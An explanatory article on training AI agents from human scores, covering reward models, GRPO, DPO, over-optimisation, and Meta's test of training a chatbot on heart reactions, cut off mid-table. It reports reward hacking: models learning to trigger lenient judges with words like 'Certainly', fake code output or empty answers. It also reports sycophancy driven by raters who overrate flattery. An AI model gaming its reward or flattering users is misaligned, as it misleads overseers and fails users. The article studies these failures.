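# Improving AI agents with scored human feedback, in the prompt or in the weights

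## How a human score can change what an agent does next

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools and observing the results. A customer-service system that looks up an order, reads the shop's refund policy and issues a payment is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question from memory is not. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) divide such a system into the language model and the harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and tracks the task's progress. Developers can respond to feedback by changing either the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) or the text that the harness gives the model.

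An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final result. Developers can use two kinds of human feedback on an episode, scores and corrections. A score is a human judgement reduced to a number or a category, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or an accepted edit. A correction is a description or example of what the agent should have done. A reward is the number that a training procedure tries to raise. Developers who train on human feedback compute the reward from scores, and must decide, for example, whether a customer who leaves without saying anything counts as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither.

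### Where the scores come from

Most of the classic work relied on paid annotators. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even with this guidance, the contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. They also had to guess what somebody else wanted, because they hadn't written most of the requests.

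Expert reviewers can judge things that an annotator can't, such as whether a refund complied with the shop's policy or whether a piece of code will break in production. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes experts who evaluate a model on one kind of task, for accuracy as well as preference. Experts' time is expensive, so they give fewer scores. Users cost nothing extra and know whether they got what they wanted, but they see only their own case, and most never press a feedback button.

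That last problem leads developers to move from explicit feedback towards implicit feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) defines explicit feedback as what people give on purpose, such as ratings and corrections, and implicit feedback as what a system records while people go about their business, such as clicks, skips or time spent on a page. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) also recorded the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of 59 crowd workers across 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised the accuracy of a model that predicts people's preferences from a low 55% to 64%. However, few refund desks will get permission to record their customers' gaze by webcam.

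Users' replies are easier to collect. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that asking for feedback can disrupt a conversation, and they look for it in existing chat logs instead. To turn replies into scores, *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model that reads the user's reaction and assigns 100 if the attempt was exactly right, 80 if it was acceptable, 20 if it needs adjusting and 0 if it was wrong. The model gives no score for silence, sarcasm or moving on without comment, which discards a lot of data but avoids inventing verdicts that users didn't give.

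Simulated users don't solve the shortage either. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with language models playing users. The models almost always gave positive feedback, while the people often gave no explicit feedback.

### One bad refund, three routes

In an invented example, a customer asks to return a pair of headphones. The shop accepts returns within 30 days and the order is 12 days old, but the agent refuses the refund without looking up the order. The customer gives the episode 2 out of 5 and comments, "you should have checked the purchase date". The shop now has one record of the request, everything the agent did, the score and the correction.

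The quickest way to use the record is to have a person or another language model turn the comment into a written rule, such as "look up the purchase date before deciding on a refund". The harness saves the rule in a memory store, a collection of notes outside the model. When the next customer asks for a refund, the harness searches the store, finds the rule and copies it into the prompt. This is called in-context feedback, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The rule can take effect on the next request, and anyone at the shop can read or delete it. But it takes up room in every prompt that includes it, and it has no effect when the search misses it.

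*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and much-copied version of this loop. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A language model then reads the attempt and its score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the agent reads before it tries again. The memory held at most the last few reflections. On AlfWorld, a set of household chores in text form, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials. This setting was easier than a refund desk because simple automatic checks provided the scores and the agent could retry the same task. At a refund desk, the next customer will have a different order and complaint.

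The note therefore has to remain useful after the case that produced it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this with separate stores for events and lessons. In its example, an agent fails a coding problem three times, retrieves the three failures, concludes that it keeps failing to handle empty input lists, and saves only that conclusion. Designers also have to decide how much evidence a note needs. A memory tool in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) gives 3 or 4 points for a revision or a complaint, 2 for a stated preference and 1 for a pattern in someone's behaviour, and keeps only passages with at least 5 points. Under that rule, the headphone complaint alone would not be enough.

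The same record can also go into a training set. Somebody can use the comment to rewrite the episode so that the agent looks up the order first, and supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability that the model will produce the rewritten steps. The score of 2 out of 5 doesn't show what the agent should have done, but it can label the episode as a training example for a reward model, which is trained to predict the score a person would give and can then guide further training of the agent. Both methods change the model's parameters, or weights, and the change persists without taking up room in the prompt. One record has little effect, however. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings. Nobody can delete a bad lesson from the trained weights the way they can delete a note.

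The third use makes the agent try more than once without changing the agent itself. In best-of-N selection, the agent produces N attempts at one request, a reward model scores each of them, and the harness keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the standard uses of a reward model. If the reward model's training data included the refund record and many like it, an attempt that skips the purchase date should score lower than one that doesn't.

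Selection can only choose among the attempts the agent makes. If the agent checks the date in one attempt out of ten, four attempts will include at least one that does so about 34% of the time, and sixteen attempts about 81%, but the shop pays for all sixteen on every request. Unlike a chatbot's drafts, an agent's attempts can have real effects, such as issuing four refunds, so they have to run on a copy of the shop's system or stop before the agent acts on its plan. To avoid paying for extra attempts on every request, developers can fine-tune the model on the winning attempts, a method Lambert covers as rejection sampling.

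### Fitting a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for the whole request and attempt. They then fit that number to human judgements, using one common method if people rated attempts one at a time and another if people compared them.

For single ratings, a binary classifier will do. The developer picks a cut-off, say 4 stars and up counts as good (y = 1) and anything less as bad (y = 0), and the model outputs a probability p that the attempt is good. Training lowers the loss

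−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The headphone episode has y = 0, so the loss is about 1.20 if the model gave it p = 0.7 and about 0.11 if it gave p = 0.1. Lambert describes the same calculation for models that learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and notes that it doesn't need paired attempts. This suits live products, where a customer sees and rates only one attempt.

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Give each attempt a reward r, and let the probability that a person prefers attempt a to attempt b depend only on the difference:

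P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Training lowers −log P over all the pairs that people judged, where P is the predicted chance of the choice they made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each pair changes the weights in proportion to 1 − P, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently has little effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They also assumed that 10% of human answers were random, because people misclick and lose concentration at some constant rate however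 obvious the right choice is.

Rankings are an efficient way to collect pairs. The contractors in the OpenAI experiments ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Star ratings can also be turned into pairs. If one attempt got a 5 and another at the same request got a 2, the first is preferred. This discards the size of the gap, so 5 against 2 counts the same as 3 against 2. For Llama 2, Meta accounted for the gap by adding a term that required a wider margin between the rewards when the ratings were far apart. Lambert recounts that the team dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

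The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward for a given request changes nothing. A Bradley-Terry reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high one shows only that people would prefer that attempt to the others, not that it was acceptable. This matters for agents because the better of two botched refunds still gets the higher reward. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adds that rewards for different requests need not share a scale, so a 3 for a refund and a 3 for an address change may mean different things.

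It also assumes that a single ranking exists. Zeng and colleagues give a counterexample with three people and three answers. The first person ranks them 3, 1, 2, the second 2, 3, 1 and the third 1, 2, 3. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these pooled preferences, because they run in a circle. This may not come up much with contractors following one rulebook, but it seems much more likely with a product's whole customer base.

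### Training the policy

The trained reward model can now score far more attempts than any group of people could. What remains is to change the agent so that it earns higher rewards. At this stage researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives probabilities to possible outputs in a given context. The standard objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

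The reference model is usually the version from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each output the policy produces. It is the average logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The KL penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Its random errors (noise) average out, but its systematic errors (bias) don't, and a policy that moves far from familiar outputs will produce some that the reward model scores wrongly.

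In the exact solution to this objective, each output's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The agent in the earlier example checks the purchase date in one attempt out of ten. If checking earns 2 more points of reward than not checking, the trained agent would check 45% of the time with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.5, and 23% with β = 2. If the reference model never checks the date, no reward will make the ideal policy start, because any multiple of zero is zero. Developers therefore have a good reason to supply some demonstrations first.

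There are far too many possible outputs to compute this solution directly, so training approaches it in small steps. The basic step, a policy gradient update, samples an attempt from the policy and adjusts the weights to make that attempt more likely, in proportion to its reward. Star ratings are all positive, so this update also raises the probability of bad attempts, though less than that of good ones. It works much better to subtract a baseline, the expected reward for this request, and use the remainder, called the advantage, in place of the reward.

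An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs less memory and computation because it doesn't use a second network for this. The policy makes several attempts at the same request, and their average reward serves as the baseline. If four attempts at the headphone refund receive rewards of 5, 3, 2 and 2, the mean is 3 and the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The update makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely, and the second has no effect. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities. In *DeepSeekMath*, the KL penalty is a separate term in the update with β = 0.04, and each group has 64 attempts.

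GRPO as published also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 1.22 here, which turns the advantages into +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. In a group with rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 4, the standard deviation is small, so the 4 gets an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than the 2s got in the other group. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the group's rewards provide no signal.

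For an agent, the more serious problem is that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the third attempt greeted the customer politely, read the policy correctly and then failed to look up the order, the update discourages all three actions equally. Polite greetings will also appear in good attempts, so the effects on them should cancel out over many groups, but this takes a lot of attempts. The customer's comment identified the mistake in seven words, but that information was lost when the feedback was reduced to a number. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewards for each step of a solution, which narrow the search for the error if a person or program can judge the steps.

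A real customer rates one attempt, not a group of four, so the other scores usually come from the reward model, which rates attempts no customer saw. The attempts should come from the current version of the policy (on-policy data). *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early on, but training on the changing model's answers later did clearly better. The test used mathematics problems and a small model, but the reason should apply more widely: after some training, old attempts contain mistakes the agent no longer makes and lack the new ones it has picked up.

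Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and the sampling. It takes the pairs that people compared and adjusts the policy so that the preferred attempt gains probability relative to the other, measured against the reference model. DPO needs less memory and less code, but Zeng and colleagues warn that it can put probability on outputs that neither the reference model nor the comparisons cover. They cite a test in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

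### How the methods arrived

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the same method on language models to produce InstructGPT. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2023 Reflexion put feedback in the prompt. By 2026 GRPO and its variants had become a standard part of training, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists reward models, programs that check answers, and language models that grade against a written rubric as sources of reward. Companies have also trained deployed systems on feedback from their users. Meta has trained a chatbot on heart reactions, OpenAI has used thumbs-up data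 from ChatGPT, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its agent every few hours on what programmers do with its work.

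## What happens when a noisy score is optimised

Training an agent against a reward model reliably raises the reward but doesn't always improve the agent's work. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers had often seen over-optimisation by 2022, but measuring it carefully would have meant paying for human ratings throughout training.

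### An experiment with a stand-in for people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that cost by using a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold score.

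The copy's score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed at first, levelled off and then fell. Larger copies and more training data both raised the gold score's peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, copies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

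To describe these curves, the researchers measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Setting the gold score to zero at the start, they fitted

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the copy's errors reduce that improvement. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

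For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 attempts per request. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion attempts, so the compute required is alone enough to keep best-of-N from reaching the worst part of the curve. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a KL penalty, its divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

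The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score.

Newer judges haven't removed the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against language models that compare two stories, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. One policy, trained against a judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale but had dropped to 501 by training step 460. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that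 gave only a verdict, but policies trained against them reached lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

The two kinds of judge also had different training, the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, and a small follow-up with another gold model was inconclusive. The result may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning. Developers still have reason to doubt that the reward model that is most accurate on old data will train the best agent.

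All these experiments measure only the copy's departures from the gold model. Gao and colleagues point out that real labellers also make mistakes, such as choosing an answer that merely looks like what they wanted.

### Noise and bias

Suppose the true values of a refund agent's attempts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each attempt's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The harness runs 16 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

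The scores have a variance of 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Half of the variance in the scores comes from value and half from error, so the winner's expected value is only half its score, or 1.25. In general, with normal distributions centred on zero,

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

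The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but the gain is real and grows with the number of attempts to choose from. Picking the best of 256 gives an expected value of about 2.0. More accurate scores also increase the gain. If four people rate each attempt independently and the shop averages their scores, the variance of the error falls to a quarter. This raises the expected value of the best of 16 to 1.58, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge.

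Bias works differently. Let q be the quality of the agent's work and f the amount of flattery in its messages. Customers benefit from a little warmth and suffer from a lot of it, but they overrate it at every level:

value = q + f − f²

score = q + 3f − f².

With q held fixed, the changes from an agent that doesn't flatter at all are:

| Flattery (f) | Change in score | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
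| 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| 1.0 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2.0 | +2.00 | −2.00 |

Training on the score pushes the agent to f = 1.5, where the score peaks and the value is 0.75 below where it started. Averaging a thousand ratings doesn't reduce the error, 2f, because every rater makes it. The value to customers is highest at f = 0.5. Up to that level, the score and the value rise together, so a developer who checked the agent at this stage would find nothing wrong. The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering its users had gone well past this stage.

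The difference between noise and bias also explains the shape of the gold curves. Independent normal noise can slow the rise of the gold score but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the reward models' errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

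### When the score is a single yes or no

Many scores have only two values: a customer presses thumbs-up or doesn't, and a programmer accepts an edit or rejects it. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the chance that a good attempt gets a yes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the chance that a bad one does. If a share g of the attempts are good, the average reward is g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR. Subtracting this baseline gives the expected advantages:

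good attempts: (1 − g) × (TPR − FPR)

bad attempts: −g × (TPR − FPR).

An imperfect judge multiplies both advantages by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index or J, which is 1 for a perfect judge. If a judge approves 80% of correct refund decisions and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5 and the learning signal is half as strong. If it approves 80% of both, J is zero and the agent learns nothing. J can also be negative, since customers may well like refunds that the shop didn't owe them. If they approve 70% of wrong decisions and 40% of correct ones, J is −0.3 and training makes the agent worse.

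In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same rule for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not its direction. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while flipping some of the verdicts at random. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. In their theory, if J is positive, random errors only delay learning, and the agent eventually does as well as it would have with a perfect judge.

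Other experiments partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the peak score on programming tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, in runs with a single random seed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of wrong verdicts. In one, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on a mathematics test after the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. When training is limited, noise that only slows learning can still lower the final score.

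All of this assumes that the errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that a model could learn to trigger in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on decimal addition and subtraction, using a judge that accepted every correct answer and any wrong answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept its arithmetic sound. Its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect judge. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

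J was never negative in this experiment, because the judge accepted every correct answer. J failed to predict the collapse because the judge's wrong verdicts all fell on Python-style answers, which earned the reward whether or not they were right. Ordinary answers earned it only when they were right. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends on how often the model already shows the triggering behaviour and on whether that behaviour tends to go with correct answers.

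The judge's overall error rate was a poor guide to how much harm it did. A judge that accepted answers slightly off in one direction did more harm than one that accepted them in both directions, even though the first judge made fewer errors at the start. Wrongly rejecting answers did much less harm than wrongly accepting them. When the judge rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

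Gupta and Joshi also find in their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while false approvals that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. For example, language models acting as judges have approved answers consisting of a single colon. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model and none trained agents on long tasks, so it is unclear how much of this applies to a refund desk.

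### Rare but enormous errors

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model gets badly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error shrinks at least exponentially as the error gets larger. In a heavy-tailed one it shrinks more slowly, so enormous errors, though rare, can still be likely enough for the policy to exploit despite the penalty.

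Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a policy produces one of these outputs in 1 episode out of 200 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least about 5 points. Raising an event's probability from a tiny q to a small a produces a KL divergence of about a × log(a/q), which is 0.08 here, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16 selection.

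The policy can gain the same 5 points with even less divergence, about 0.00015, by aiming for errors above a million in one episode out of 200,000. No fixed KL penalty would stop this, and the agent's work would be no better than before. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, gaining 5 points through errors above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 2,500.

Real reward models may not have this weakness. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and their clearest test, on text written by a language model, suggested that the rewards have light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 2 points above normal text, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.

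Capping the reward rules out the problem but can cause another. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

The same proofs imply that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, weakening the KL penalty should keep increasing real value, yet the gold scores in the 2022 experiment fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment depended on value. In one of their examples, a judge's errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling attempts. The very highest scores then go to middling attempts that the judge happened to overrate, not to excellent ones. So even errors that average out can mislead a search if they are larger for some kinds of work than for others.

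### How far people agree

Agents' work is hard to grade, even for experts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI and human work without telling them which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. This figure counts a tie against a win as half an agreement, so two people choosing at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Agreement was lower for more capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, so scores may get noisier as agents improve.

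How often graders agree depends on what they are asked. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests agents on freelance projects, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had done a job acceptably. When they compared two agents' work and could call a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, though they rarely picked opposite winners. Percentage marks are harder still to agree on. The graders of business-school cases in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had training in this kind of marking, but only 46.7% of their paired scores were within ten points of each other, and on one case the marks ranged from 0% to 100%.

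We can estimate J roughly from how often graders agree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. If they were all equally likely to be right and made errors independently, each was right about 84% of the time, which would put J at about 0.67 and mean that training kept about two thirds of the signal. But two graders who both enjoy flattery will agree with each other, and this calculation will count their shared bias as accuracy.

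### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for noise is to collect more ratings. A majority vote of three such contractors would be right about 93% of the time. Collecting more comparisons to train the reward model helps more slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

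√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The reason is that M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log M.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, and the trend held even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. Over that range, the number of comparisons, M, grew 500-fold, while √log M grew by 40%. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. They have tested selection and reweighting of existing answers, but not yet policy training or human raters.

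Developers can also average several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that this reduces reward hacking by bringing the average closer to the true reward. However, the average keeps any errors that all the models share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a search can exploit such errors. If every model learned from customers who overrate flattery, the average will overrate flattery too.

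Different models used as judges can still make the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged answers to school mathematics problems. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimates that nine leading models used as judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

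Early stopping means ending training near the peak of the gold curve. In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. A real developer has no gold score to watch and must pay for new human ratings or find some other measure of success. More customer ratings wouldn't help with the flattering refund agent, because they contain the same bias. The shop would have to check whether the agent's decisions followed shop policy.

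Developers can reduce over-optimisation by collecting new judgements on what the agent does now, retraining the reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount while roughly doubling the labelling cost. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and extra rounds do not reduce the losses from ordinary noise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach.

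How many true labels a developer needs depends on the error. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect judge at one training step in ten prevented most of the plateaus. Preventing the collapse required one at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

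## Meta AI: training a chatbot on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward, trained a version of the chatbot on it and tested that version on live users.

Meta's researchers wanted users' own reactions because they think annotators are poor stand-ins for users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their judgements learns what researchers believe users want. This criticism is fair, but hearts are also an incomplete measure of what users want. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, and these cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Somebody who asks for a tax deadline and gets the right date will probably leave without giving a heart.

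### Do hearts predict whether users return?

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". To test the link to satisfaction, they checked whether new users' first-day reactions were related to being active 8 to 14 days later. The analysis controlled for factors including the number of prompts each user sent and images they generated on the first day.

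A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of returning (an odds ratio of 1.08). The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, so if 30% of users would otherwise return, an odds ratio of 1.08 means 31.6% would.

These are correlations. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case getting more hearts from them wouldn't improve retention. Ten percentage points is also a very large change when the average message has a 0.1% chance of getting a heart.

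### Predicting hearts

The reward model was Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a classification head. It takes up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, and the chatbot's reply as input, and estimates the probability of a heart. A million examples at the natural rate would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share to 10%, or 100,000. This inflates the model's estimates (an output of 50% corresponds to a true chance of about 0.9%) but doesn't change how it ranks replies.

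Every reply without a heart counted as a 0, including those that users liked but didn't react to. A single missing heart is therefore very weak evidence that a user disliked the reply, so the model has to learn from averages over many replies.

To compare training on single ratings with training on pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a classifier on the rest. It picked the preferred answer only about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew.

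On later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it ranked a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

Meta also found that the heart model can be used to test a chatbot as well as train it. The team gave ten earlier versions of the chatbot the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates that A/B tests had measured. A developer can therefore score a new version before release and hold it back if the predicted heart rate falls. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality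 and safety, because the heart score mostly captures a positive tone.

With only ten versions, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, so the result couldn't show how strong the correlation would remain once a model was optimised against the score.

### Three rewards and their weights

A chatbot trained only to earn heart reactions would probably learn to charm users without helping them, so Meta combined the heart reward with two others. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored helpfulness and an 8-billion-parameter one scored safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons.

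The usual way to combine rewards is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. This lets a model offset a bad score on one measure with a good score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward included points for good habits, such as grounding its answers in tool results. The agent could earn those points even when its answer was wrong, and they were often easier to get than the point for correctness.

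The effective weights of the rewards can also differ from the ones the developer chose. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when normalised rewards are correlated, a weighted sum counts their shared part more than once. By its formula, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two rewards with a correlation of 0.5 act like 0.62 and 0.38 on the underlying independent components. The paper's proposed correction did not improve accuracy on held-out tests.

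Meta used a variant of the method in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024). *The Perfect Blend* argues that one set of weights on reward scores can't suit every request. For example, weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10% may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. The method sorts prompts into tasks, gives each task its own reward model, and uses weights to set how much each task's updates count. In Meta's experiment, the safety model scored responses to adversarial prompts, the helpfulness model scored responses to instruction and reasoning prompts, and the heart model scored responses to prompts from live traffic.

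The policy was an instruction-tuned Llama3-70B model. Meta fine-tuned it with a KL penalty on the best of four replies to each prompt, as judged by the relevant reward model. Meta trained three versions, all with a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and a safety weight of 0.3. The heart weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. A run of roughly 10,000 steps took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs.

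### The live test

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts in each arm. The heart and "bye" rows below come from the chatbot's replies to users, and the other rows come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
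| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
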